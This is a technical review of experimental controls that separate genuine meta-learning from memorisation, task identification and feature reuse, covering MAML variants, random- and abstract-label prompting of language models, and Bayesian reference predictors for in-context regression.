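# Experimental controls that separate learning content from learning to learn

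## What would count as learning to learn

Meta-learning means training a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data, an ability often called "learning to learn". Researchers have reported this ability in image classifiers that tell apart two new kinds of animal after a few photographs, in language models that pick up a task from examples in a prompt, and in game-playing agents that improve from one attempt to the next without further training. A model may do well on a new task because it acquired a way of learning and applied it, or because it stored so much about the training tasks (their solutions, useful features of their inputs, a list of which tasks exist) that it had little left to learn. Both kinds of model can get the same test score, so telling them apart takes experimental controls, which are extra comparisons where the two explanations predict different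 results.

For example, a video game player might spend an hour losing to a boss, the powerful enemy at the end of a level, before winning on about the twentieth attempt. Most of that hour is spent finding the boss's weak spot. A friend who has watched then takes the controller and wins on the second attempt, within five minutes. The friend has learned how to beat this boss, but the quick win is no evidence of whether they also got better at working out how to beat bosses in general. Testing that would require a new boss with a different weak spot.

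### Tasks, training and adaptation

In this literature, a task is a complete learning problem, made up of a set of possible inputs, a rule for how they arrive, and a loss function, which measures how bad the model's answers are. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses the example of sorting photographs into cats and dogs. Ordinary training works with thousands of photographs but not with ten per species. Practice on many pairs of species can help with a new pair, because telling cats from dogs takes much the same skills as telling cats from horses, such as finding the animal, picking out its ears and nose, and tracing its outline. The training tasks are drawn from the training-task distribution, which is the set of all such pairs and their frequencies.

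Test material can be new in three ways. A new photograph of a cat is only a new example of an old task. Telling cats from horses is a new task from the same distribution, if the researchers kept that pair out of training. Sorting lung scans into healthy and diseased is an out-of-distribution task, meaning one that the training-task distribution could not have produced. Both its images and its categories differ from those used in training.

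Hoppmann and Scholz use the term meta-overfitting for a model that adapts well to its training tasks but badly to other tasks from the same distribution. To measure it, they first subtract the model's loss on each task's training data from its loss on that task's test data. They then sum these gaps over the held-out tasks and subtract the sum for the training tasks. A small difference suggests that the model doesn't depend heavily on individual training tasks. It doesn't show how well the model would perform outside the distribution, since both sets of tasks came from inside it.

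Learning to learn involves two processes that run at different speeds. The outer process is training, which slowly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network computes. The inner process, which is faster, adapts the model to one task. In some systems it also changes the weights. In others the weights stay fixed, and everything the model learns about the task is in its context, the examples or record of experience in its input. Improvement that comes from the context alone is called in-context learning.

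In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment and receives rewards, which are numbers scoring how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and an episode is one attempt at the task, from reset to end. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a racing game in which each task has its own degree of slipperiness. The agent can learn how to steer and brake once, but it has to find out how slippery the road is on each track. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) distinguish reinforcement learning, which produces a policy, from meta-reinforcement learning, which produces the algorithm that produces the policy. They add that an algorithm fitted to a particular set of training tasks may need less data on similar tasks but work on fewer kinds of task than a hand-designed one.

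### The kinds of learner

The best-known gradient-based method is MAML. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, trained a network's starting weights θ so that one or a few steps of gradient descent, the standard procedure for nudging weights in the direction that lowers the loss, would suffice on a new task. With a single step the adapted weights are

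θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where L is the loss on the new task's few examples, ∇L its gradient and α the step size. The outer process searches for the θ that gives the lowest loss after this step, summed over the training tasks. The learning rule itself is ordinary gradient descent, so what meta-learning contributes is the place to start from.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) puts the inner learning into the memory of a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step. That state persists across the episodes of one task and resets when the next task begins. A conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly tunes the network's weights to increase total reward over all the episodes.

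Garg, Tsipras and Liang (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers (networks that read a sequence and can draw on every earlier item in it) to predict a function's output for a new input, given example input–output pairs from that function. On linear functions not seen in training, the predictions were about as accurate as those of least squares, the optimal method for that problem.

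The remaining learners are sequence models that imitate behaviour. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains a transformer to predict the actions in learning histories, which are records of other agents over many episodes of their training. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer to predict the best action in a given state from a set of past interactions. Both models fit the description in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) of agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on their context, with no change to their parameters.

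### A definition that an experiment can check

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, start from a function that takes a dataset D of labelled examples and a query x′, and returns a prediction y′:

(D, x′) ↦ y′, with D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)}.

Many functions have this form, including ones that ignore D. Kirsch and colleagues count as learning algorithms only those whose predictions improve as D grows. They compare a model's accuracy on the last query of a sequence, when it has many examples, with its accuracy on the first, when it has none. A model that climbs from 10% to 60% has learned during the sequence, but one that scores 95% on both queries has not. Accuracy on the first query reflects what the model learned in training, and the improvement from there reflects what it learned from the examples.

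The definition also applies to reinforcement learning, with small changes. The dataset becomes the record of past episodes, the query becomes the current observation, the prediction becomes an action, and improvement means more reward in later episodes. The agent's actions also determine what data it gets, so a good learning procedure must explore.

Other definitions are looser. Beck and colleagues define a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function from data to a policy. Laskin and colleagues call a policy an algorithm if it depends on a history long enough to span several updates of the agent that produced it. Neither definition requires improvement, so a network that did the same thing in every episode could satisfy both. Laskin and colleagues also argue that their model improves, but that is an empirical claim and needs evidence beyond the model meeting their definition.

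### Four kinds of behaviour

Kirsch and colleagues ask whether a trained model improves with more examples and whether its performance extends to tasks it has not seen. The two yes-or-no answers combine to give four cases.

| | Flat as examples accumulate | Improves as examples accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| On training tasks and very similar ones | Task memorisation | Task identification |
| On unseen tasks as well | Zero-shot generalisation | General learning |

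A model that has memorised its tasks does well on them from the first query, and examples do not improve its performance. In task identification, the score rises within a sequence because the examples show which known task the model has been given, but it does not rise on tasks unlike the training ones. Zero-shot generalisation is good performance on unseen tasks from the first query. It can be very useful, but it is not learning under this definition because the examples play no part. General learning requires improvement with examples on both seen tasks and considerably different unseen ones.

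These are descriptions of behaviour, and a single design can fit several of them. Kirsch and colleagues found that their transformers moved from memorisation through identification to general learning as the number of training tasks increased. So a verdict has to be about a particular trained model, because one about transformers or meta-learning in general would be hard to defend.

The distinctions in the table are also less sharp than they look, because they depend on how one counts tasks. The online post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* raises this problem with one of Laskin and colleagues' environments, a dark 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal. Each of the 81 goal positions counts as a separate task. An agent that meets a new position is therefore solving an unseen task by this definition, though most people would say it is playing the same game with the goal somewhere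 else.

Identification and learning are also hard to separate for a mathematical reason. Beck and colleagues note that an agent facing a known distribution of tasks can act optimally if it tracks the posterior over tasks, the probability of each possible task given the evidence so far. In that sense, ideal behaviour within the training-task distribution always consists of working out which task this is. Whether this counts as learning depends on how many candidate tasks there are and where they came from. Picking one of eight stored functions is a lookup, but picking one linear function among all linear functions is regression, which is clearly learning. Describing a model's behaviour as "task identification" undercuts a claim of learning only where the candidates are the tasks the model met in training, or near copies of them.

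Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim that a model has learned to learn is incomplete without a range of tasks. Duan and colleagues, for example, trained an agent on bandit problems, in which a player faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates and has to find the good ones while still collecting rewards. They drew every payout rate uniformly between 0 and 1, in both training and testing. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the agent collected 83.5 rewards on average, against 82.8 for the Gittins index (a method from probability theory that is optimal in a closely related version of the problem) and 49.9 for random play. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, at 438.9 against 463.7. These results are good evidence that the agent learned a learning procedure for bandits with steady, uniformly drawn payout rates. They don't show how the same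 network would do if the rates drifted over time. Kirsch and colleagues mean a wider range of tasks when they call a learner general-purpose. Their standard is gradient descent, which people can apply to entirely different datasets.

### The rival explanations

The simplest way for a model to succeed without learning to learn is to store the answers. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) explains when this is possible. Training tasks are mutually exclusive if no single fixed classifier can be right in all of them, as when "cat" is category 0 in some tasks and category 1 in others. The model must then use the examples. If "cat" is always category 0, one classifier can handle every training task while ignoring the examples, and it then adapts poorly to new kinds of image. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the model predicts from the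 query alone. Removing or corrupting the examples exposes this, because the score of a model that never used them will not change.

Reusable features are a subtler alternative explanation, which Finn and colleagues raised themselves. If training has produced an internal representation that suits many tasks, slight changes to the weights, mainly in the top layer, may be enough for a new one. Such a model does improve with examples, through ordinary gradient descent on well-prepared inputs, and some researchers would call that learning to learn. The improvement should shrink where the old features are of no use. The control is to check which layers change during adaptation.

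To test for task identification, researchers can calculate the exact predictions of an ideal reasoner who believes that the training tasks are the only possible tasks. If a model's answers on a new task match those predictions, the model is choosing among the training tasks rather than learning the new one.

Removing examples and testing on held-out tasks can both fail to expose a narrow heuristic. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* suggests that an agent in the dark grid needs little more than the rule "go back to where the last reward was, and otherwise wander". This rule uses the context, improves from episode to episode and works for goal positions that never occurred in training. It would be useless in a game about collecting keys and opening boxes, so testing the agent in environments that differ this much would reveal the heuristic.

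An imitator can also outscore all its demonstrators without having learned how to improve, by averaging out their mistakes. If many demonstrators each make occasional mistakes at different moments, a model that copies the most common action at each moment will make fewer mistakes than any of them. An imitator may simply be faster than its teacher, too, as Laskin and colleagues reported of theirs. To control for these effects, researchers can cut the demonstrations short, well before the teacher has finished learning, and check whether the imitator keeps improving past the best performance in its training data by more than averaging out mistakes could explain.

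## Removing or corrupting the examples

The most direct control is to remove what a model could learn from the examples and see whether its score falls. If the model does just as well when researchers block its adaptation, or when the examples carry no information about which answer goes with which input, then it already had the skill and did not learn the task from the examples. A lower score shows only that the model used something in the examples, which could be as little as the names of the possible answers.

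How researchers do this depends on where the learning happens. An image classifier that adapts by changing its weights can have some of those weights frozen. A language model's weights stay fixed anyway, so researchers tamper with the prompt instead. (In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to shuffle or remove the rewards.)

### Image classifiers without their examples

In a "5-way 1-shot" task, a classifier gets one labelled image from each of five new classes and then has to sort further images into those classes. Guessing scores 20%. MAML divides the data for each training task b into a support set S_b, which the network adapts to, and a target set Z_b, which measures how well it adapted. Its inner update is the gradient step from the previous section, taken on the support set:

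θ_b = θ − α∇L(θ; S_b)

The outer update then improves the shared starting point:

θ ← θ − η∇ Σ_b L(θ_b; Z_b)

Here η is the outer step size, and the set after the semicolon is the data for the loss. The outer loss does not include performance before adaptation.

The most direct test is to skip the inner update. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) did this in *BOIL* using miniImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Their MAML network scored 20.0% before adaptation, which is chance, and 61.8% after adapting to five images per class. The network needs the examples, but the benchmark's design almost guarantees this result because it shuffles the class numbers from task to task, which makes the tasks mutually exclusive.

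*Meta-Learning without Memorization* reports what happens without the shuffling. The researchers gave every class a permanent number and trained MAML on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. On new characters, in 20-way 1-shot tasks where guessing scores 5%, MAML got 7.8%. With the usual shuffling it gets more than 90%. The network had learned the permanent numbers of the training characters and scored highly on the training tasks before seeing any examples. The paper defines complete memorisation as

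I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0,

which means that, given the query x and the trained weights θ, the examples D carry no information about the prediction ŷ. Any other set of examples would have produced the same answer.

The paper's remedy is to penalise information stored in the weights that do not adapt. This discourages the network from storing every character's number, so it learns to rely on the examples instead. Accuracy on new characters rose from 7.8% to 83.3%. Ordinary safeguards against overfitting helped much less in a related experiment, where networks had to judge how far an object in a picture had turned from its standard position. There, the networks that memorised the training objects had a lower training error than the ones that adapted, so choosing a model by training error would have selected one that memorised.

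### What adaptation changes

A MAML network needs its examples. To find out what it learns from them, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, separated the network's last layer (the head) from the layers below it (the body). The body turns an image into features, and the head turns those features into a class number. The head has to change with every task because the class numbering does. It was unclear whether the body also learns anything new from the examples.

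"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" first trained MAML normally on miniImageNet and froze layers only at test time. With every layer free to adapt, the network scored 46.9% with one image per class and 63.1% with five. With all four layers of the body frozen, it scored 46.3% and 61.0%. The paper also compared each layer's activity before and after adaptation, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. This difference was already present a third of the way through training.

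Freezing the body at test time does not rule out that adapting it matters during training. Raghu and colleagues therefore trained a variant called ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), in which the inner loop updates only the head. A second variant, NIL ("no inner loop"), takes a network trained with ANIL, discards the head at test time, and changes no weights. It passes the labelled images and the query through the body, then weights each image's label by how similar its features are to the query's.

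| Accuracy (%) | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML: all layers adapt | 93.7 | 96.4 | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| ANIL: only the head adapts | 96.2 | 98.0 | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| NIL: nothing adapts at test | 96.7 | 98.0 | 48.0 | 62.2 |

ANIL also did at least as well as MAML on three small reinforcement-learning problems. In one, where a simulated robot has to run in a given direction, ANIL's average return was 363 and MAML's was 170.

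These results support the feature-reuse explanation that Finn and colleagues raised. The examples still matter, though, because NIL compares each query with the labelled images, and its accuracy on miniImageNet rises by 14 points when it has five per class instead of one. NIL is a learning algorithm by the definition in the previous section, but people wrote its rule, a comparison of similarities, and training contributed the features it uses.

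### Features without meta-learning

If few-shot performance comes mostly from the learned features, a network might not need to practise on few-shot tasks. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, pooled all the training classes into one large classification problem and trained a network on it in the ordinary way. They removed the last layer and froze the rest. For each new task, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the frozen network's features, using only the task's few labelled images.

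On miniImageNet, this simple baseline scored 62.0% with one image per class and 79.6% with five, far above the 48.7% and 63.1% that Tian and colleagues list for MAML. The MAML figures come from a much smaller network, so the comparison is unfair, but Tian and colleagues still got 55.3% and 71.6% with a four-layer network. That network had twice as many filters per layer as the MAML one, but width is unlikely to explain the gap, because Oh and colleagues ran MAML at the larger width and got only 47.4% and 61.8%. The strongest competing meta-learning method with the same large network, MetaOptNet, scored 62.6% and 78.6%, about level with the simple baseline.

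Two further comparisons strengthen the case for features. An earlier group had adjusted a whole pretrained network to each task's few images and scored 57.7% with one image per class. Tian and colleagues used the same architecture with frozen features and scored 61.1%, so adapting the features may even have lowered accuracy. They also trained a network on the pooled images without labels, so it never practised a classification task. With five images per class, its features were nearly as good as those from labelled training (73.0% against 73.8%).

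Raghu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. When they trained a network by ordinary classification and compared its features by similarity, it scored 39.7% with one image per class, against 48.4% after MAML training. But the two groups used different network widths, training recipes and final classifiers, and the classifier alone can change accuracy considerably. In Tian and colleagues' large network, replacing a nearest-neighbour rule with a fitted linear classifier added 8 points at five images per class. Whether meta-learning produces better features than ordinary training therefore seems to depend on these choices. Neither group found that the network's body needs to learn during the test.

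Tian and colleagues limit their claim to few-shot image classification, where each task is a choice among classes from a common pool, so the tasks can be merged into one. They expect that methods like MAML may still be preferable elsewhere, for instance in reinforcement learning.

### Forcing the features to change

Oh and colleagues objected that feature reuse might be a tendency of MAML, and a poor strategy when the new images look nothing like the old ones. Their method, BOIL ("body only update in inner loop"), reverses ANIL by freezing the head during adaptation and changing only the body, so the features must change to fit fixed class boundaries.

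In the same headless test that Raghu and colleagues used, on miniImageNet with five images per class, MAML's features gave 64.6% accuracy before adaptation and 64.5% after. BOIL's gave 32.0% before and 64.6% after, so most of their usefulness came from adapting to the examples. Almost all of the change was in the last layer of the body, while the lower layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and colours, changed little.

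BOIL's advantage was largest when training had been narrow. After training on miniImageNet and testing on makes of car, with five images per class, it scored 50.6% against 44.6% for MAML and 46.6% for ANIL. After training only on cars and testing on miniImageNet, it scored 44.5% against 30.6% for MAML and 35.4% for ANIL. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suited BOIL, but report that it still scored higher when each method had its own settings. Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Meta-ticket*, which left a network's initial weights random and used meta-learning only to choose which connections to keep. Their networks changed their features more than MAML's during adaptation, and beat MAML-based methods on unfamiliar kinds of image, by 15 points or more in some cases.

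The replies don't overturn the original finding about MAML, which Oh and colleagues' own measurements confirm, but they do rule out the broader conclusion that few-shot learners can't benefit from changing their features. Fixed features can still work well on unfamiliar kinds of images if the original training was broad enough. Tian and colleagues trained a network only on ImageNet photographs and tested it on ten datasets that included handwriting, fungi and traffic signs. Frozen features with a linear classifier averaged 68.0%, compared with an average of 60.9% for the best earlier results on each dataset. A network trained only on cars probably has more to gain from new features than one trained on hundreds of kinds of object.

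### Random labels in a prompt

Language models have no inner update to block. A typical prompt contains some inputs with their correct answers, followed by a new input, and the model continues the text. Researchers can instead break the link between inputs and answers while leaving everything else unchanged.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced every label in 16-example prompts with one drawn at random from the possible answers. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, using two inference methods for each, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Scores usually fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and mostly remained well above the models' scores with no examples.

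Labels that are always wrong are a harsher test. They are perfectly informative, so a model that learned from them would give reversed answers and its score would collapse. In several cases, the models kept more than 90% of the benefit of having examples. One model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points in classification but, like the others, still scored higher than it did without examples.

The benefit therefore came largely from other things in the prompt. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the answer itself. Giving inputs without answers, or answers without inputs, was about as bad as giving no examples. The models could already classify a glowing review as positive, and they seem to have used the examples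 to identify what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out.

One of the models, MetaICL, had been trained further on many tasks with examples in the input to improve its in-context learning. Random labels lowered its score by less than a point. Min and colleagues suspect that such training encourages a model to rely on the simpler parts of a prompt, such as its format. The Omniglot experiment with permanent class numbers suggests a related reason. If "positive" means the same thing in every training task, a model can do well without using the pairing of inputs and labels in the prompt.

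Some of this robustness reflects poor performance to begin with. Several model and method combinations were barely better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On a set of financial news sentences, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but did learn in the looser sense of adjusting to the topic, the answers and the format.

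### Correct, random and abstract labels

Random labels show what a model can do when the examples don't link inputs to their correct labels. Testing whether the model can learn such a link requires labels whose meaning it can't rely on. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a third condition, in which arbitrary symbols consistently replace the usual answers. A made-up prompt shows how the three conditions differ.

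| Film review in the prompt | Correct labels | Random labels | Abstract labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | positive | negative | 1 |
| Dull from start to finish | negative | negative | 0 |
| The cast is superb | positive | positive | 1 |
| I want my money back | negative | positive | 0 |
| I loved every minute | ? | ? | ? |

When the labels are correct, we can infer little from the model's answer of "positive" for the last review. The model could have learned the pattern from the four examples, or it could have recognised film reviews next to the words "positive" and "negative" and performed a task it had already learned.

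In the random column, good and bad reviews are equally likely to carry either label, so the pairs contain no pattern to learn. A model that still consistently answers "positive" across many such prompts is relying on knowledge from training. If it starts guessing instead, its earlier answers depended on how the reviews and labels were paired.

In the abstract column, the label's meaning doesn't help the model. Only the pairs show that 1 goes with good reviews, so a model that reliably labels good reviews 1 must have used the pairs. Pan and colleagues randomly reassigned the symbols for every prompt because they found that models already associate "0" with negative. They also removed any wording that described the task. A model that succeeds with random labels but fails with abstract ones can recognise a familiar task but can't learn new labels for it.

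Pan and colleagues use "task recognition" for the ability that remains when labels are random, and "task learning" for the ability to use new input–label pairs. They tested both on 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxic language, the topic or stance of a text, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. They used GPT-3 at four sizes (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA at four (7 to 65 billion) and OPT at six (350 million to 66 billion). Prompts contained 8, 16 or 32 examples, and they averaged the results over three wordings of each prompt.

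Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the number of examples increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples, and the smallest OPT model by about 5. Small models with few examples did about as well with random labels as with correct ones, which agrees with Min and colleagues. Larger models with more examples did better with correct labels, because their accuracy improved with correct labels but not with random ones.

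Small models did poorly with abstract labels however many examples they had. In large models, accuracy climbed steeply with the number of examples, and with 32 it was well above accuracy with random labels. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct, meaningful ones. The largest LLaMA model still did worse with abstract labels, but it was improving in the same way. Letters and numbers worked better than symbols such as "@" and "#", perhaps because they are more common in ordinary text. Accuracy improved less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment classification.

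This is good evidence that the larger models used the pairs, but it is less clear how much they learned from them. In the film example, a model that already has a concept of sentiment only needs to work out that sentiment is relevant and which symbol stands for which side. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the symbols back to concepts it already has. The image experiments show that a model can handle abstract labels without learning new features from the examples, since NIL copes with shuffled class numbers using frozen features and a fixed rule for comparing images.

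### Longer prompts and later models

The flat curve for random labels turned out to hold only for short prompts. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) analyzes an ideal predictor whose training tasks come in clusters of similar tasks. Each example changes how probable each cluster is and shifts the predictor's estimate of the task within each cluster. Under the paper's assumptions, the change in cluster probabilities dominates when there are few examples, so the predictor retrieves a familiar kind of task. With many examples, the shift within clusters dominates, and the predictor fits the examples in the prompt.

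For random labels, this implies that accuracy should hold up at first and then fall once the predictor starts fitting the noise. Lin and Lee report the eventual fall in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4, and say that earlier studies missed it because they used too few examples. So if changing the labels doesn't affect a model's accuracy at 16 examples, that doesn't show the model is unable to learn from them. It may need more examples to outweigh what it learned in pretraining.

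Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed the two abilities through training by repeating the three conditions on saved versions of open models, including the Pythia family and OLMo-7B. Accuracy with random labels and accuracy with abstract labels often moved in opposite directions from one saved version to the next, in some models more than half the time. Wang and colleagues call this competition. Two scores that fluctuated independently would also do so about half the time, so the count is weak evidence that one ability grows by weakening the other. It is better evidence that the two are separate, since a single underlying skill should raise both scores together.

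On current evidence, the claim that labels hardly matter holds for small models, short prompts and familiar tasks, but not for language models in general. The experiments tested only models from early 2024 or before, which are far less capable than the systems of late 2026. Most were also base models, without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Pan and colleagues cite a parallel study by Jerry Wei and others (2023) in which instruction training strengthened models' reliance on the ordinary meanings of labels more than their ability to learn new ones. Greater size and further training may therefore change the gap in different directions, so its size in a current model has to be measured on that model.

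### Identification needs examples too

A model that learns a task from examples must do worse without them, so sensitivity to the examples is necessary for learning. It isn't sufficient, because a model that already knows the task may also need the examples to identify it.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove a version of this. They assume that the training text is a mixture of tasks that are different enough to tell apart, none of them extremely rare. A model trained well on such a mixture then comes close to the best possible accuracy on any of those tasks once its prompt contains enough examples. The number of examples it needs grows only moderately (polynomially) as the required accuracy and reliability rise. Its accuracy improves with more examples, as a learner's would, but the examples only identify which of the training tasks it should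 perform.

Correct pairing can also affect a model that only identifies tasks it has already stored. Suppose the model has stored one task that labels reviews by their sentiment and another that gives the opposite label. The reviews and the list of possible answers are the same in both, so only the pairs show which task applies. Random labels would not favor either task, and reversed labels would reverse the model's answers, just as they would for a model that learned the rule from scratch. Pan and colleagues' random-label condition therefore measures only the kind of identification that works without the pairs. To separate identification that depends on the pairs from learning, researchers need either a task that the model cannot have stored or a calculation of what a model that knew only its training tasks would answer.

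## Comparing the model with one that knows only its training tasks

To tell task identification from learning, researchers can compare a model with reference predictors, which are calculated exactly from stated assumptions. One assumes that the training tasks are the only possible tasks, and the other assumes that any task of that kind is possible. The two make different predictions on a task that was not in training, so researchers can check which one the trained model resembles.

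### Two ideal predictors

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) applied this control to linear regression. Garg and colleagues had trained transformers on an unlimited supply of linear functions, but Raventós and colleagues used a fixed pool of M functions, so a model could in principle store them all.

Each task is a hidden list of D coefficients, w. An example consists of an input x, which is a list of D random numbers, and a target

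y = w·x + ε,

where w·x multiplies each input number by its coefficient and adds up the results, and ε is random noise with variance σ². The model sees some examples from one task, then a new input, and has to predict the target. Its loss is the squared error.

Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of all the targets that are still possible, weighted by their probability given the examples. The noise averages out to zero, so this prediction is ŵ·x, where ŵ is the average of the possible coefficient lists, weighted in the same way. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a list w is proportional to how likely it was beforehand (its prior) times how well it explains the examples. For Gaussian noise, the second factor is exp(−E(w)/2σ²), where E(w) is the sum of the squared errors that w makes on the examples:

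E(w) = Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)².

The two reference predictors differ only in their priors. The memoriser gives each of the M training tasks the same prior probability and every other task none. Its estimate is therefore a weighted average of the training tasks:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−E(wᵢ)/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−E(wₗ)/2σ²).

The name refers to the stored list of tasks. What the memoriser does with the examples is task identification.

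The other predictor assumes that each coefficient comes from a standard normal distribution, so any list is possible but very large coefficients are unlikely. Its prior is proportional to exp(−|w|²/2), where |w|² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Multiplying this by exp(−E(w)/2σ²) gives a bell-shaped distribution over w. The average of such a distribution is at its peak, where E(w) + σ²|w|² is smallest. Setting the gradient to zero gives

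ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their targets and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line by least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

A case with one coefficient shows how much the two estimates can differ. Suppose the only training tasks are lines through the origin with slopes +1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. The test task has a slope of 0.5, and for simplicity every example has x = 1 and y = 0.5. On the first example, slope +1 has a squared error of 0.25 and slope −1 has one of 2.25. The memoriser therefore gives slope +1 about 55 (e⁴) times as much weight as slope −1, and its estimate is 0.96. The ridge estimate is 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

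| Examples seen | Memoriser's slope | Ridge slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

When the true slope is 0.5, the memoriser assigns more probability to the wrong slope, +1, as it sees more data. After ten examples, it favours +1 by odds of e⁴⁰ to 1. It would still do very well on either of its training tasks.

### How many training tasks it takes

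Raventós and colleagues used 8 coefficients, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. They drew the M training tasks from the standard normal distribution and trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences, each with new inputs and noise. They then tested it on the training tasks and on newly drawn ones. The new tasks are out-of-distribution only in their coefficients, because they are still linear and their inputs and noise follow the same distributions as in training.

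With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the transformer's error stayed close to the memoriser's. It was near the lowest possible on training tasks and much higher than ridge regression's on new ones. With more training tasks, the transformer's error became more like ridge regression's. The transformer began to do much better than the memoriser on new tasks, but somewhat worse on training tasks. The worse performance on training tasks is odd, because training rewards a model only for how well it does on those tasks, where the memoriser is the best possible predictor.

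The change may have occurred only because the transformer had not trained for long enough to store so many tasks. To test this, Raventós and colleagues trained the transformer on two or four times as many sequences from the same pool of tasks. The extra training moved its predictions towards the memoriser's for smaller pools and towards those of ridge regression for larger ones. The direction changed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), which Raventós and colleagues call the task-diversity threshold. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹², which stayed the same when they trained it for four times as many steps.

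They also considered whether the transformer had memorised the tasks imprecisely, since an imprecise memory would also cover similar tasks and might help with new ones. To test this, they built a smoothed memoriser that spreads each stored task over nearby ones, and chose the amount of smoothing that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. In another test, they moved gradually from one training task to another and measured the error along the way. With 2⁵ training tasks, the transformer matched the memoriser along the whole path. With 2¹⁵, it matched ridge regression even at the midpoint, far from any task it had trained on.

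This control works only where the two reference predictors give different predictions. If the pool is large enough, some stored task will be close to almost any new one, and choosing it will be about as good as regression. A small pool is enough for this with one coefficient, but the number of tasks needed grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. At the threshold, the memoriser was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the comparison was informative. Raventós and colleagues also increased the number of coefficients from 8 to 32 with a pool of 2²⁰ tasks. The memoriser's predictions moved further from those of ridge regression, while the transformer's stayed close to ridge regression's. The threshold rose only from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶.

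These results are strong evidence that the transformers trained on large pools of tasks were not choosing among those tasks. Kirsch and colleagues had seen a similar change with image tasks, but had no exact memoriser to compare their models with.

### Training length matters too

A model that matches ridge regression at one point in training may not match it later. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed this with Omniglot characters. They gave a transformer eight labelled characters and asked for the label of a ninth. The model could copy the label from any of the three examples that belonged to the ninth character's class. It could also ignore the examples and rely on memorised labels, because each class kept the same label throughout training.

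Singh and colleagues used a separate test for each strategy. To test copying, they randomly relabelled two familiar classes as 0 and 1, which made the memorised labels useless. To test memorisation, they kept the usual labels but left the ninth character's class out of the examples. During training, accuracy on the copying test rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on the memorisation test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not show that the model was losing the ability to use its examples. Most of the runs lasted 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000, before the peak.

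This rise and fall is called transient generalisation. Increasing the number of classes from 1,600 to 12,800 slowed the decline but did not stop it, and making the network deeper had no consistent effect. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, at least while the runs lasted. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, but they suggest that ordinary text may delay the effect because it contains many rare words.

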